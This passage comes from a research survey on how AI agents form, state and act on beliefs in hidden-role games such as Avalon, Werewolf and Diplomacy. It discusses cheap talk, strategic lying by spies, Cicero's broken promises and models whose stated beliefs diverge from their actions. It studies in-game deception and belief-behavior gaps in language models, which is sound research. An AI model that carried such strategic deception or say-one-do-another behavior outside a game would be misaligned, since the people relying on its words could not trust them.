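where *w* is the weight of that kind of event, *d* is the direction in which it points and *c* is the credibility of its source. If an accusation from a fully trusted player adds 1 to the log-odds, a suspicion of 40% rises to about 64%. If the accuser is only half as credible, it rises to about 52%. Anyone can trace why a number changed, but Gao and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the result is not a true Bayesian probability. DeepRole's likelihoods, by contrast, come from the strategies it computes.

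Researchers can also look for beliefs inside the model. They record its activations in many games where they know the answer, then fit a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts the answer from the activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used probes to find representations of what different characters in a story believe. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared probes with asking the model directly in three kinds of game, including one with a hidden impostor. The probes were more accurate for four of the five hidden facts tested.

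That doesn't mean the model used the answers internally but left them out of its output. A probe is trained on the correct answers, so it can reveal information that the model never uses. Its output also can't help teammates during a game unless somebody translates it into words.

### Whether stated beliefs match behavior

If a model's messages describe player 3 as a probable spy but it acts as though player 3 were loyal, its teammates can't rely on those messages. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a way to test for this mismatch without needing to know the model's preferences. They ask the model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. If the probability reflects all the model's information about the case, also knowing the decision should not help anyone predict the truth.

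They tried this on four medical tasks with four model setups, and the decisions contained extra information in all 16 combinations, though usually only a little. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by an average of 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

Newer models do well on a related test. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including Werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. They checked whether a single number, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For the most capable models, it predicted them well, and one directly stated probability did over 90% as well as a number inferred from all the other answers. The stated probability did much worse for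 weak models, which also changed their decisions when the same bet was reworded.

These results are encouraging for an agent that speaks from its beliefs, but the models in the Werewolf test were reading transcripts of other agents' games. They answered as a player who wasn't the werewolf, and no other player would hear their answers. A spy in a live game, by contrast, has good reason to state a false belief. *MafiaScope* (2026) lets researchers compare what an agent says privately with what it says to the group. After every public remark, it prompts each agent for its beliefs in a separate conversation and keeps the answers out of the agent's memory of the game.

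Even an honest agent may fail to act on what it knows. Sobotka and colleagues had models play repeated two-player games against an opponent with fixed habits. In about 95% of the games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the belief that a probe decoded from its activations. The probe was hardly necessary for this result, because a simple predictor using only the list of past moves estimated the opponent's habits almost as well. The models would also have played better by acting on their own stated beliefs. The main experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The newer GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap when it had two actions to choose from, but not when it had three.

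*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that had to fetch a key and reach a goal on a grid. It gives three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The researchers measured how much value each action lost compared with the best action under the decoded belief. Letting the model reason first cut the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the decoded belief became less certain. I'd treat the size of that drop with caution because the calculation also needs an estimate of the model's goals. For actions taken without reasoning, that estimate predicted only 29% of the model's choices, and guessing at random among the four possible actions would get 25%.

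Their finding about timing matters more for communication. The model typically chose its action about halfway through its reasoning, a median of 523 tokens (word fragments) before the choice appeared in the text. A remark from the middle of that reasoning might therefore sound undecided even though the model had already chosen.

### Whether explicit beliefs improve results

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test in a hidden-role game, Werewolf. Agents saw summaries of their belief tables in 200 games and played 200 matching games without them. The villagers' side won 39% of the games with summaries and 20.5% of those without. The witch, a villager who can poison one player, poisoned an ally in 4 of the games with summaries and 22 of those without.

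Other results from the same study make it doubtful that better beliefs led to better votes. Agents chose the player their table ranked as the top suspect only about 21% of the time. When only the villagers' side had tables, it won 25.3% of its games, which is too close to 20.5% to count as a clear improvement with samples of this size. The villagers won 31.3% when only the werewolves had tables, which is odd if tables help whoever holds them. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. Their comparison games also removed the beliefs from the prompt but kept the parts that discuss them, so some of the gap may reflect how agents respond to an incomplete prompt.

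The 21% figure probably understates how consistent the agents were. A werewolf already knows its teammates, so its top suspect will usually be a player it wants to protect. When only one side had tables, werewolves acted against their top suspect 9% of the time and villagers did so 37% of the time. The villagers also had reason to hesitate, since their top suspect was a werewolf only 49% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random guess. Telling agents more firmly to follow their tables barely changed what they did and didn't improve their results.

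Other attempts have also had mixed results. When Sobotka and colleagues put decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models changed their actions considerably but didn't reliably earn more. Kostka and Chudziak tested written beliefs with three agents delivering food, medicine and security to city districts. GPT-3.5 did better when it wrote down both its own beliefs and its expectations of the others. GPT-4o did well whether or not it wrote these down, and a small Llama model did worse when it wrote down its own beliefs as well as its expectations of the others, rather than the expectations alone. All of these models are now well behind the best ones.

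Training may help more than prompting. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for correct answers, made several families of models better at working out players' hidden teams in Avalon. It also warns that overall game results may hide these gains, because winning also depends on other skills.

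### When copies disagree

The argument that identical agents have no public beliefs worth announcing is also weaker for language models. Smolin and Wilder had the same model reason about the same case several times from scratch, and asked it repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in its answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

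Two copies of DeepRole given the same votes will compute the same public belief, but two copies of a language model may draw different conclusions from the same transcript about which players to suspect. If one language model then explains how it interpreted player 3's vote, the other may learn something, even though neither has any private information.

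## Turning beliefs into sentences

DeepRole's human teammates never saw its belief table, and even two copies of one language model can interpret the same votes differently. In both cases an agent could say something useful, but it first has to turn numbers into words. It needs a proposition, which picks out a set of entries in the table. For example, "players 1 and 2 are both loyal" covers 18 of the 60 entries. The total probability of those entries is the agent's confidence in the proposition, and it needs a word that conveys that confidence. It also needs a reason to make this remark now, because the table supports hundreds of true remarks and most of them wouldn't be useful to the other players.

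### How likely is "probably"?

Many linguists treat words like "might", "probably" and "must" as thresholds on probability. On this view, "player 3 is probably a spy" is true for a speaker if the probability they give to player 3 being a spy is above some threshold, and stronger words have higher thresholds. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, added such thresholds to their earlier model of sentences about belief. They chose the thresholds that made the model's scores best match people's ratings.

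| Word | Lowest probability at which it applies |
|---|---|
| could, might | 0.20 |
| may | 0.30 |
| likely | 0.70 |
| believes | 0.75 |
| should | 0.80 |
| must, certain | 0.95 |

After the failed mission with players 1 and 5, player 5, if loyal, is certain about player 1 and can say "player 1 must be a spy." Player 2, if an ordinary Resistance player, thinks there is a 60% chance that player 1 is a spy, which is enough for "might" but not for "likely". But player 2 also thinks there is a 40% chance that player 3 is a spy, so "might" fits both. Player 2 can distinguish them better with a comparison, "player 1 is more likely to be a spy than player 3", which needs no threshold, only one probability larger than the other.

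The word "knows" is harder for an agent to use. Ying and colleagues define knowing as having a belief that passes the threshold and is true. An agent can't tell from its own table whether a belief is true, so when it says "I know player 3 is a spy," it can only mean that it is very confident.

To test the model, the researchers had 42 people write sentences about a figure in a maze like the earlier one, and about 200 others rate some of those sentences. The model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average ratings, while the best result from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, was 0.52.

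That supports the general approach more than the particular numbers. To keep the calculation manageable, the model limited the figure's degrees of belief to multiples of one-third, or of one-half once the figure had ruled something out. No possible belief fell between two-thirds and certainty, so the thresholds of 0.70 for "likely" and 0.95 for "must" always gave the same result, and the ratings couldn't be used to distinguish them.

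### The listener may use the words differently

An agent's thresholds are only useful if its listeners have similar ones. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to assign a probability to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but mostly gave somewhat higher probabilities. The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%.

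In Avalon that gap could change the direction of a remark. An ordinary Resistance player starts out 50% suspicious of everyone else. If somebody then says "it's possible that player 3 is a spy," a typical language model would stay where it was, whereas a person who took the word to mean 37% would become less suspicious. (The human average hides a split, with some people putting "possible" near zero and others near 50%.)

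*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event is common or, among equally common events, when its consequences are more severe. Petridis and colleagues gave the models each expression without context, so their numbers may not carry over to a heated argument about who sabotaged a mission.

Listeners can learn how a particular speaker uses words like "might" and "probably". In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen briefly exposed people to a speaker who used these words either cautiously or confidently, and found that people then interpreted that speaker's words accordingly. This should help an agent with fixed thresholds, since people would have only one pattern to learn. Agents that talk only to other software could send the probability itself.

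Even a correct probability can leave out how much evidence is behind it. In *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty*, Herbstritt and Franke (2018) had people imagine drawing some of the ten balls in an urn and then predict the color of the next one. After seeing 6 red balls out of 8, most people said the next ball would "probably" be red. After seeing 3 out of 4, they were almost evenly split between "probably" and "possibly". The proportion was 75% both times, but eight balls are better evidence than four. DeepRole's table doesn't record this difference in evidence. A 50% suspicion looks the same whether no one has voted yet or ten votes have pointed in opposite directions, though a person would probably want to describe the two situations differently.

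### Choosing words by their effect

Thresholds determine which sentences a speaker could truthfully say, but usually several qualify. A speaker who is 80% sure that player 3 is a spy could truthfully say either "might" or "probably". In the Rational Speech Acts framework, the speaker chooses by imagining how each sentence would change a listener's beliefs. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the framework in detail.

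The calculation starts with a literal listener, who hears a sentence *u*, discards every state of the world in which it is false and rescales the rest. Call the resulting probabilities *L*₀(*s* | *u*). A speaker with beliefs *b* then chooses among sentences with probability

$$P_S(u\mid b)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_s b(s)\,\log L_0(s\mid u)\;-\;C(u)\Big]\Big)$$

The sum is largest when the listener ends up with beliefs close to the speaker's. *C*(*u*) is a penalty on the sentence, based for example on its length, and *α* sets how reliably the speaker picks the best sentence.

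For a small example, suppose the state is the speaker's own level of suspicion, in nine steps from 20% to 100%, and the listener starts by treating all nine as equally likely. With thresholds of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.95, "might" is true at all nine levels, "probably" at four and "must" only at 100%. The speaker knows its own level, so the sum has one term. If every word has the same penalty and *α* is 1, the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener gives to the correct level after hearing it. At 80% suspicion, those probabilities are 1/4 for "probably" and 1/9 for "might", so the speaker says "probably" 69% of the time.

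| Speaker's suspicion | Says "might" | Says "probably" | Says "must" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% to 90% | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| 100% | 8% | 18% | 73% |

Raising *α* to 4 makes the speaker at 80% choose "probably" 96% of the time.

A more sophisticated listener can now infer how suspicious the speaker is from the choice of word. On hearing "might", a literal listener gives a 44% chance that the speaker's suspicion is 70% or higher. A listener who knows how the speaker chooses words lowers that to 17%, because a speaker that suspicious would more often have said "probably". This listener infers an upper limit that isn't in the definition of "might". Merlin can exploit this inference by saying "Player 3 might be a spy" when certain of it. The statement is literally true, but most listeners will conclude that Merlin has only a mild suspicion.

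The formula assumes that the speaker wants the listener to know the truth, which is wrong for a spy. It also rules out ordinary overstatement, which people use all the time. Suppose a speaker is 91% sure that David is loyal. A literal listener who hears "David is loyal" assigns zero probability to every state in which he's a spy, while the speaker still gives those states 9%. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under the formula the speaker would never say "David is loyal."

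Herbstritt and Franke avoid this problem by comparing the two sets of beliefs with a measure that is always finite. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) instead replaces literal truth in the speaker's calculation with a rule about what a speaker may assert in each state.

Teammates also speak to coordinate their actions, and Sbardolini (2021) argues in *Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty* that "might" can help them do so. Suppose two people want to eat at a restaurant if it's close and stay home if it's far, but above all want to make the same choice. If the distance is borderline, one may think it's close but suspect that the other disagrees, so saying "it's close" may not settle the matter. Saying "it might be close" reveals the speaker's uncertainty and, in Sbardolini's model, can improve their chances of choosing the same thing. A sentence with "might" also works as a suggestion.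 After "it might be raining," people expect "let's stay in" and find "let's go out" odd. Similarly, "player 3 might be a spy" suggests leaving player 3 off the team, even when the speaker thinks player 3 is more likely loyal.

### How Avalocution talks

In 2025, West and Fendt built Avalocution on top of DeepRole. It is the closest thing to the talking DeepRole that Serrino and colleagues had in mind. Avalocution has about 100 sentence templates, each labeled by hand with the belief it conveys and how confident a speaker should be to use it. Filling in the players' names turns these into more than 1,000 possible remarks. The program doesn't use a listener model.

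| Template | Belief conveyed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "this pick has no spies" | The proposed team has no spies | 90% |
| "wow, interesting pick" | The proposed team has no spies | 30% |
| "I know you're a spy" | The person addressed is a spy | 90% |
| "X is resistance" | X is loyal | 85% or 90% |

West and Fendt kept the templates short and informal because they found that the language models in other Avalon agents wrote messages that sounded too much like essays. Templates also make it possible to see exactly which belief each remark came from.

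At the start of every proposal and every vote, each bot has a certain chance of speaking, which rises as missions fail. To work out what the bot believes, Avalocution takes DeepRole's public table, sets the entries in which that bot is a spy to zero and rescales the rest. At the beginning of a game, this leaves 36 of the 60 entries. It then generates every remark the bot could make and puts them through three filters:

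- The remark has to make sense in the situation. "Why repick?" is only available if the proposed team is the same as the previous one.
- The bot has to be at least as confident as the remark implies.
- The bot must not be 100% certain of everything the remark conveys.

West and Fendt illustrate this with a bot called Carlos, who is 91% sure that David is loyal. In their explanation, Carlos may say "David is resistance", which conveys 90% confidence, but not "David is resistance for sure", which requires 93%. Their table of templates, however, lists 85% for "David is resistance". Carlos can say it under either figure, but a bot that was 87% sure could say it only if the table is right.

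Each remark that passes gets a score with two parts. The first is the confidence surplus, which is how far the bot's confidence exceeds what the remark conveys. For "David is resistance" it is 1 percentage point using the figure in the explanation and 6 points using the one in the table. A smaller surplus is better, which discourages understatement. A bot that is 95% sure a team is clean is allowed to say "wow, interesting pick," but the surplus would be 65 points, so it will usually say something stronger. The Rational Speech Acts speaker also avoids understatement, but it does so by comparing how different sentences would affect a listener.

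The other part of the score rewards novelty. Avalocution averages what the bot's earlier remarks conveyed, adds the implied claim that the bot itself is loyal, and favors remarks that differ from the result. Suppose Carlos hasn't spoken yet. If he is loyal and nothing else has happened, David has a 50% chance of being loyal, so "David is resistance" would differ from what Carlos has already conveyed by about 40 points. Repeating it next turn would add almost nothing, but if Carlos later changes his mind about David, saying so would score well. The program picks at random from the remarks that pass, favoring higher scores.

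A remark counts as novel here if Carlos hasn't said it before, even if his listeners already know it. Three bots could tell a player the same thing one after another, and each would count its remark as new.

The filter against certainty has a similar weakness. If Carlos and Erin go on a two-person mission that fails, Carlos won't say "Erin, I know you're a spy," because his claim to be loyal already implies it. Leaving this unsaid is sensible if everybody can follow the logic, but West and Fendt report that some of their participants approved teams that had to contain a spy. The bots would have been certain about those teams, so the filter would have blocked a plain warning.

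### What the players thought

West and Fendt tested Avalocution with 30 undergraduates. Each student played three games with the bots, one as an ordinary Resistance player, one as Merlin and one as the Assassin, and then filled in a survey.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The bots communicated directly | 87% |
| The bots communicated indirectly | 83% |
| A human player could have made these remarks | 87% |
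| A human player could have made these picks and votes | 77% |
| The remarks influenced my picks and votes | 73% |
| The remarks made the game more fun | 90% |

Twenty-two of the 30 thought the remarks had influenced how they played. This suggests that people understood remarks based on DeepRole's table and took them seriously, which nobody had shown before with DeepRole. It doesn't show that they played better, because a remark can persuade somebody to make a mistake, and people aren't always good at judging what influenced them. Nobody played against silent bots for comparison, and the study didn't measure any effect on win rates.

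The study would have been too small to reliably detect anything but a very large difference in win rates. Thirty students played three games each, for a total of 90 games. If half of those games had been silent, the difference between the two win rates would have had a standard error of about ten percentage points.

The participants were also a friendly audience. Some received course credit and others knew the researcher, who sat with them while they played. Eighteen had played Avalon before, but only one had played more than 25 games. They especially liked the rude remarks, such as "reject this trash." Several said the game felt more like a logic puzzle than a social game, and 63% wanted bots that could understand what people said and reply. Avalocution's bots can't process what the human or the other bots say, so the talk could affect only the human's choices.

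### Why the bots have no secrets to tell

Every Avalocution bot talks as if it were an ordinary Resistance player, even if it is Merlin or a spy. The program chooses the bot's messages without using the extra knowledge those roles have. The bot's votes and proposals still come from DeepRole, which uses its real role.

This is a neat way to keep Merlin hidden. Like everyone else's, Merlin's remarks are vague because the beliefs behind them are vague. A spy sounds like a loyal player without being specially programmed to lie. But the remarks also contain no private information. Given the public table, the bot's seat and its earlier remarks, the bot is equally likely to make a given remark whether it's Merlin, a spy or an ordinary Resistance player. A listener using Bayes' rule would multiply all 60 entries in the table by the same number, which would leave the table unchanged after rescaling.

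Avalocution's talk is therefore useless to a listener who already has DeepRole's public table. This problem is more severe than the earlier one with announcing public beliefs, because here Merlin has valuable information and the program prevents Merlin from conveying it. None of the gain that Carminati and colleagues calculated for Merlin's information can come through Avalocution's sentences.

People who don't have the table can still learn from a remark like "David is resistance". Such a remark could help a human spy as well as a Resistance player, by showing the spy which players look suspicious to others.

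West and Fendt recognize that the bots are indirect only when they are unsure, whereas a good Merlin is indirect despite being certain. They suggest using machine learning to teach bots when to be indirect. One option is to reward a speaker for persuading its teammates. A Merlin trained this way would have to let some of its knowledge affect what it says, and the Assassin would be listening for signs of that knowledge.

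### Cicero tied its words to moves

A few years earlier, Meta's AI researchers had built Cicero, an agent that based its messages on planned actions. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command European powers, negotiate with one another and then submit their moves. Players often promise to support each other, but they don't have to keep their word.

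Cicero's planning component first chose a set of moves. Its language model then wrote messages to fit them, so if France intended to send a fleet to Portugal, its messages would reflect that. The team, posting as MetaAI_Official in an online question-and-answer session, said that without the plans the language model wrote messages that contradicted the agent's intentions and the position on the board. With them, Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of people who played more than one game.

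Messages about moves are easier to check than messages about beliefs. If France promises to go to Portugal in Diplomacy, everyone finds out within a turn whether it did, while an accusation in Avalon may remain unproven until the game ends. But Cicero's strong results in Diplomacy don't show how much its messages helped, since it was also an excellent strategist.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 180 games among copies of Cicero in which only three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Messages about moves gave the best results, adding about 0.2 supply centers (the territories that count toward winning) compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. By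 comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

So meaningful messages made little difference, if any. This may be because copies of the same program can already predict each other fairly well, much as copies of DeepRole compute the same public belief. The result may therefore understate how much Cicero's messages helped when it played with people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games in which two to four humans played alongside copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them. The humans entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation, so the researchers could see when a message changed someone's mind. Moves suggested by one human to another changed the recipient's plan 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to humans. The same method would work for Avalocution if players recorded how they meant to vote before reading the bots' remarks.

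The researchers counted broken promises to humans in 0.76% of Cicero's messages, compared with 1.5% of messages between humans. (The software that counted these was right only about half the time when it flagged a broken promise, so the exact rates are doubtful.) Yet the humans, who knew some of their opponents were programs, thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, about twice the rate for messages from other people.

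## Updating beliefs from what others say, including lies

Avalocution's bots speak from DeepRole's table, but nothing anyone says to them can change it. A Resistance player knows that two of the other four players are spies, so they would be wrong to believe every remark. But ignoring the chat would waste information, because even a lie is evidence if some players are more likely than others to tell it.

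### What a remark is worth as evidence

DeepRole learns from a vote by asking how likely that vote would be under each role assignment. The same method works for speech. On hearing a message *m*, a listener multiplies each entry in the table by the probability that the speaker would have said *m* if that assignment were true, then rescales:

$$b(\rho\mid h,m)\;\propto\;b(\rho\mid h)\;P(m\mid\rho,h)$$

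Only the ratios between these probabilities matter. "I'm Resistance" is worthless as evidence if spies say it as often as loyal players do. If spies would make some remark only half as often as loyal players, hearing it halves the odds that the speaker is a spy. (A Rational Speech Acts listener reasons in the same way, but assumes that the speaker wants to inform.)

In the earlier example, where the mission of players 1 and 5 failed, player 2 is an ordinary Resistance player. For player 2, five pairs of spies are still possible, each with a probability of 20%: players 1 and 5 together, or one of them with player 3 or player 4.

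Now players 1 and 5 accuse each other. If only one of them is a spy, the loyal one knows who sabotaged the mission and says so, and the spy has little choice but to return the accusation. Suppose this happens with probability 1. If both are spies, each would be turning on a partner, so suppose they do it with probability 0.2. The chance that both are spies is then

$$\frac{0.2\times0.2}{0.2\times0.2+0.8\times1}=\frac{1}{21}\approx0.05$$

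| Player 2's belief | Before the accusations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 5 are both spies | 20% | 5% |
| Player 1 is a spy (same for player 5) | 60% | 52% |
| Player 3 is a spy (same for player 4) | 40% | 48% |

Player 2 still can't tell which of the two accusers is a spy, because the quarrel would sound the same either way. But the quarrel does affect whom player 2 should take on the next mission, which needs three people. Before the quarrel, players 3 and 4 were as good a choice as any other pair, with a 1 in 5 chance that both were loyal. That chance is now 1 in 21, compared with 5 in 21 for a pair made up of one accuser and either player 3 or player 4. Player 2 should therefore risk taking one of the accusers rather than leave both behind.

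Who is speaking also matters. Suppose player 3 now says "I believe player 1," in a game without Merlin. A loyal player 3 would know no more than player 2 and might back either accuser, but assume a spy would back a partner 80% of the time. Player 2's suspicion of player 1 then rises from 52% to 67%, even though player 3 defended player 1. If player 2 expected spies to avoid backing their partners, the same remark would lower that suspicion.

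### When talk between rivals stays informative

The 0.2 is a guess about how spies behave, and they can change their behavior. If the Resistance treats a quarrel as good evidence that players 1 and 5 aren't both spies, two spies who have just failed a mission together should stage one. If spies always quarreled then, the 0.2 would become 1, and player 2's belief would stay at 20%.

Cheap-talk theory studies when talk stays informative after speakers and listeners have adapted to each other. Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. Player 5's accusation is not self-signaling, because player 5 wants the others to believe it whether player 5 is loyal or the spy who sabotaged the mission.

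Interests can also conflict only in part. Suppose Sally, the job applicant from earlier, has an ability anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. She wants the employer to think she is better than she is by an amount *b*, but no more, because she doesn't want a job she can't handle. Precise claims can't work, because if the employer subtracts something from whatever she says, she will add it back on.

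A vague claim can still work. If *b* is 0.1, Sally can credibly say whether she is above or below 0.3. The employer then takes "below" to mean 0.15 on average and "above" to mean 0.65. A Sally with an ability of 0.2 would like to pass for 0.3, but the only exaggeration available would take her all the way to 0.65, so she tells the truth. The dividing line is at

$$a=\tfrac12-2b$$

because a Sally exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two claims. Once *b* reaches a quarter, there is no room for a line and nothing she says is informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved the general result. The informed party reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and if the two sides settle on the most detailed arrangement available, talk becomes more informative as their preferences get closer.

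In Avalon, loyal players want the same thing and spies want the opposite, so in theory a listener can learn little from any statement a spy could copy at no risk. But some statements are risky to copy. A spy who accuses somebody must either hurt a partner or name a loyal player whose later missions may succeed. People are also less strategic than the theory assumes. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk did better than was theoretically possible, and they take it as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. A listener that has learned from real games can exploit this, but spies who have learned how it interprets their statements may fool it badly.

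Plans are easier to judge than accusations. For plans, Farrell and Rabin also ask whether the speaker would still want to follow through once the listener believed them. Susan passes this test if she wants to eat with Roberto and tells him where she is going, because she then expects to find him there. Likewise, if players 2 and 4 are both loyal and willing to gamble on either accuser, "let's try player 1 first" helps them vote for the same team, even though they learn nothing about player 1 from it. A spy can propose the same plan, but the other players will see in the next open vote whether the spy follows it.

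### Why Merlin can't just be accurate

Merlin's remarks reach the Assassin too, and the Assassin can use Bayes' rule as well as anyone. Suppose an ordinary Resistance player's accusations are right half the time and Merlin's are always right. The spies know who is loyal, so they start with a one-third chance that player 3 is Merlin. If player 3 is the only one to have accused anybody, *k* correct accusations raise that chance to

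$$\frac{2^k}{2^k+2}$$

This gives 50% after one, 67% after two and 80% after three. In the earlier example, Merlin's hints stopped being worthwhile once the Assassin found Merlin two-thirds of the time, so two are enough to cancel the gain from them.

Merlin can't easily help the Resistance without also helping the Assassin identify Merlin. If ordinary players are only guessing, teammates should take player 3's accusation seriously only because player 3 might be Merlin, which is what the Assassin wants to know. The Assassin learns this faster than the teammates do, because a spy can tell immediately which accusations are correct. Merlin could make deliberate mistakes, but these also mislead the Resistance.

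Merlin would be harder to identify if the other players inferred roles more accurately. If ordinary players' accusations were right 80% of the time, two correct ones from player 3 would raise the Assassin's estimate that player 3 is Merlin to only 44%. A good belief table could therefore protect Merlin as well as improve the team's votes.

The problem would remain even if Merlin could prove what he says. *Lobbying with two audiences* studies a speaker who can make verifiable statements to two listeners, and finds that in some cases the speaker still reveals everything in private but not in public.

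Human games suggest that the danger is real. Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, recorded 20 six-player games with typed chat. The Resistance won three missions in 16 games, and the Assassin then correctly named Merlin in nine of those (56%), compared with 25% expected from random guesses among the four loyal players. Spies who lied more often were also better at finding Merlin. The researchers suspect that Merlin players reveal their identity by contradicting the lies. This evidence is tentative because the study had few games and tested several relationships, but it suggests that a lie can help the spies even when nobody believes it.

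### Reading roles from a transcript

Stepputtis and colleagues also asked language models to work out the roles in six of these games, using the chat, the record of missions and votes, or both. For comparison, people who hadn't played in those games read the full transcripts. The F1 scores below combine the share of a side's players that the reader correctly identifies with the share of the reader's assignments to that side that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

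| Reader and evidence | Finding loyal players | Finding spies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, chat only | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, game record only | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, both | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| People, both | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.34 |

GPT-4 got much more from the chat than from the record. The record contained enough evidence to identify spies, since DeepRole did so from the record alone, but GPT-4 couldn't use it. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old, but it suggested having a language model read the chat and another program do the deduction.

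Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CSP4SDG*, tried this on the same collection of games. A small language model turns each part of the transcript into statements that a solver can use. Hard constraints, such as a failed mission having at least one spy on it, eliminate role assignments. The solver scores the remaining assignments by how many of the players' claims they make true:

$$S(a)=\Big(\prod_{c\in A,\;a\models c}w_A\Big)\Big(1+\sum_{h\in H,\;a\models h}w_h\Big)$$

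Here *A* is the set of firm claims, such as "I am Percival" or "X is evil." Each claim that is true under assignment *a* multiplies the score by *w*_A, which is 10,000. *H* is the set of weaker hints, including mild suspicions, votes and proposed teams, each of which adds a little. Dividing each score by the total turns the scores into probabilities.

The rule is easy to inspect, but it has a serious flaw, which the failed mission shows. If players 1 and 5 firmly accuse each other, both claims are true only if both players are spies. The rule therefore applies its factor of 10,000 twice to that pair and once to each of the other four pairs. Player 2 would become more than 99.9% sure that both accusers are spies, whereas the earlier calculation reduced that chance from 20% to 5%. Even if the language model recorded the accusations as mild suspicions, with the manual weight of 0.2 each, the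 chance would rise to about 23%.

This happens because an accusation's score depends on its target and not on whether the speaker is a spy under the assignment being scored. Xu and colleagues prove that their method closely matches strict logic when all firm claims are true, but spies have good reason to make false ones. Counting a claim only under assignments in which its speaker is loyal would at least move player 2's belief in the right direction. It still wouldn't account for false claims by Merlin, who is loyal but sometimes pretended to be Percival in these games.

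The chat still helped a little. From an outsider's viewpoint, the solver gave a player's true role an average probability of 0.28 with hard constraints alone, 0.33 with firm claims added, and 0.34 with hints as well. From an ordinary loyal player's viewpoint, the average rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and then 0.60. A loyal player lied about their role in only four of the games studied, two of Avalon and two of Mafia, so the results provide very little evidence about that kind of lie.

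Language models did worse without the solver. Five of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, scored between 0.14 and 0.16 from the outsider's viewpoint, below the 0.27 expected from random guessing. They may have been confidently wrong, which scores lower on this measure than admitting ignorance. They reached only 0.19 even when the prompt included the solver's answer, although copying it would have scored 0.34. So giving a language model an accurate belief table doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

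### How GRAIL listens

GRAIL, the Avalon agent in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, keeps its belief table outside the language model. It plays a six-player version with four Resistance players and two spies, always on the Resistance side. This version has no Merlin or Assassin, so GRAIL never has to hide what it knows.

GRAIL stores its beliefs in a factor graph, a network that connects unknown quantities to the rules and evidence about them. The unknowns are the six players' sides, and one rule is that exactly two players are spies. A small neural network also uses the approved teams, the votes on them and the mission results to estimate the probability that each player is a spy. The researchers trained this network on more than 100,000 games between people, mostly from ProAvalon, without the chat. They later found that 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been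 enough.

DeepRole relies on strategies it has computed, while GRAIL's network has learned what votes usually reveal about real people. GRAIL then uses max-product belief propagation to combine the estimates. For each player, this algorithm compares the best-scoring complete assignment of roles in which that player is a spy with the best-scoring one in which the player is loyal. DeepRole would instead add up all the assignments of each kind.

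The language model does the listening. In each round, it reads the chat and GRAIL's current beliefs, then states for each player whether suspicion should increase, decrease or stay the same. GRAIL converts the answer into a starting probability of being a spy:

$$p_j=\begin{cases}0.5+\beta&\text{increase}\\0.5-\beta&\text{decrease}\\0.5&\text{same}\end{cases}$$

With *β* at 0.1, "increase" changes the starting odds from 1:1 to 3:2. In Bayesian terms, the language model classifies only the direction of the evidence, and *β* sets its strength. The researchers keep *β* close to zero early in the game and raise it later.

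This limits how much damage a persuasive lie can do. Without the graph, the largest version of Llama 3.1 won only 10% of its games, compared with 35% for the medium-sized version. The larger model's loyal agents kept giving in to spies who said things like "I should be in the party."

The method also loses information. It adjusts one player at a time, so it can't express "players 1 and 5 aren't both spies." The closest it can get is to reduce suspicion of both, but that also makes it more likely that neither is a spy, which the failed mission has ruled out. The graph has no fixed rule to prevent this, because it learns what a failed mission means separately for each player. The language model is also given only the current round's chat, so it can't compare what a player says now with what they said two missions earlier.

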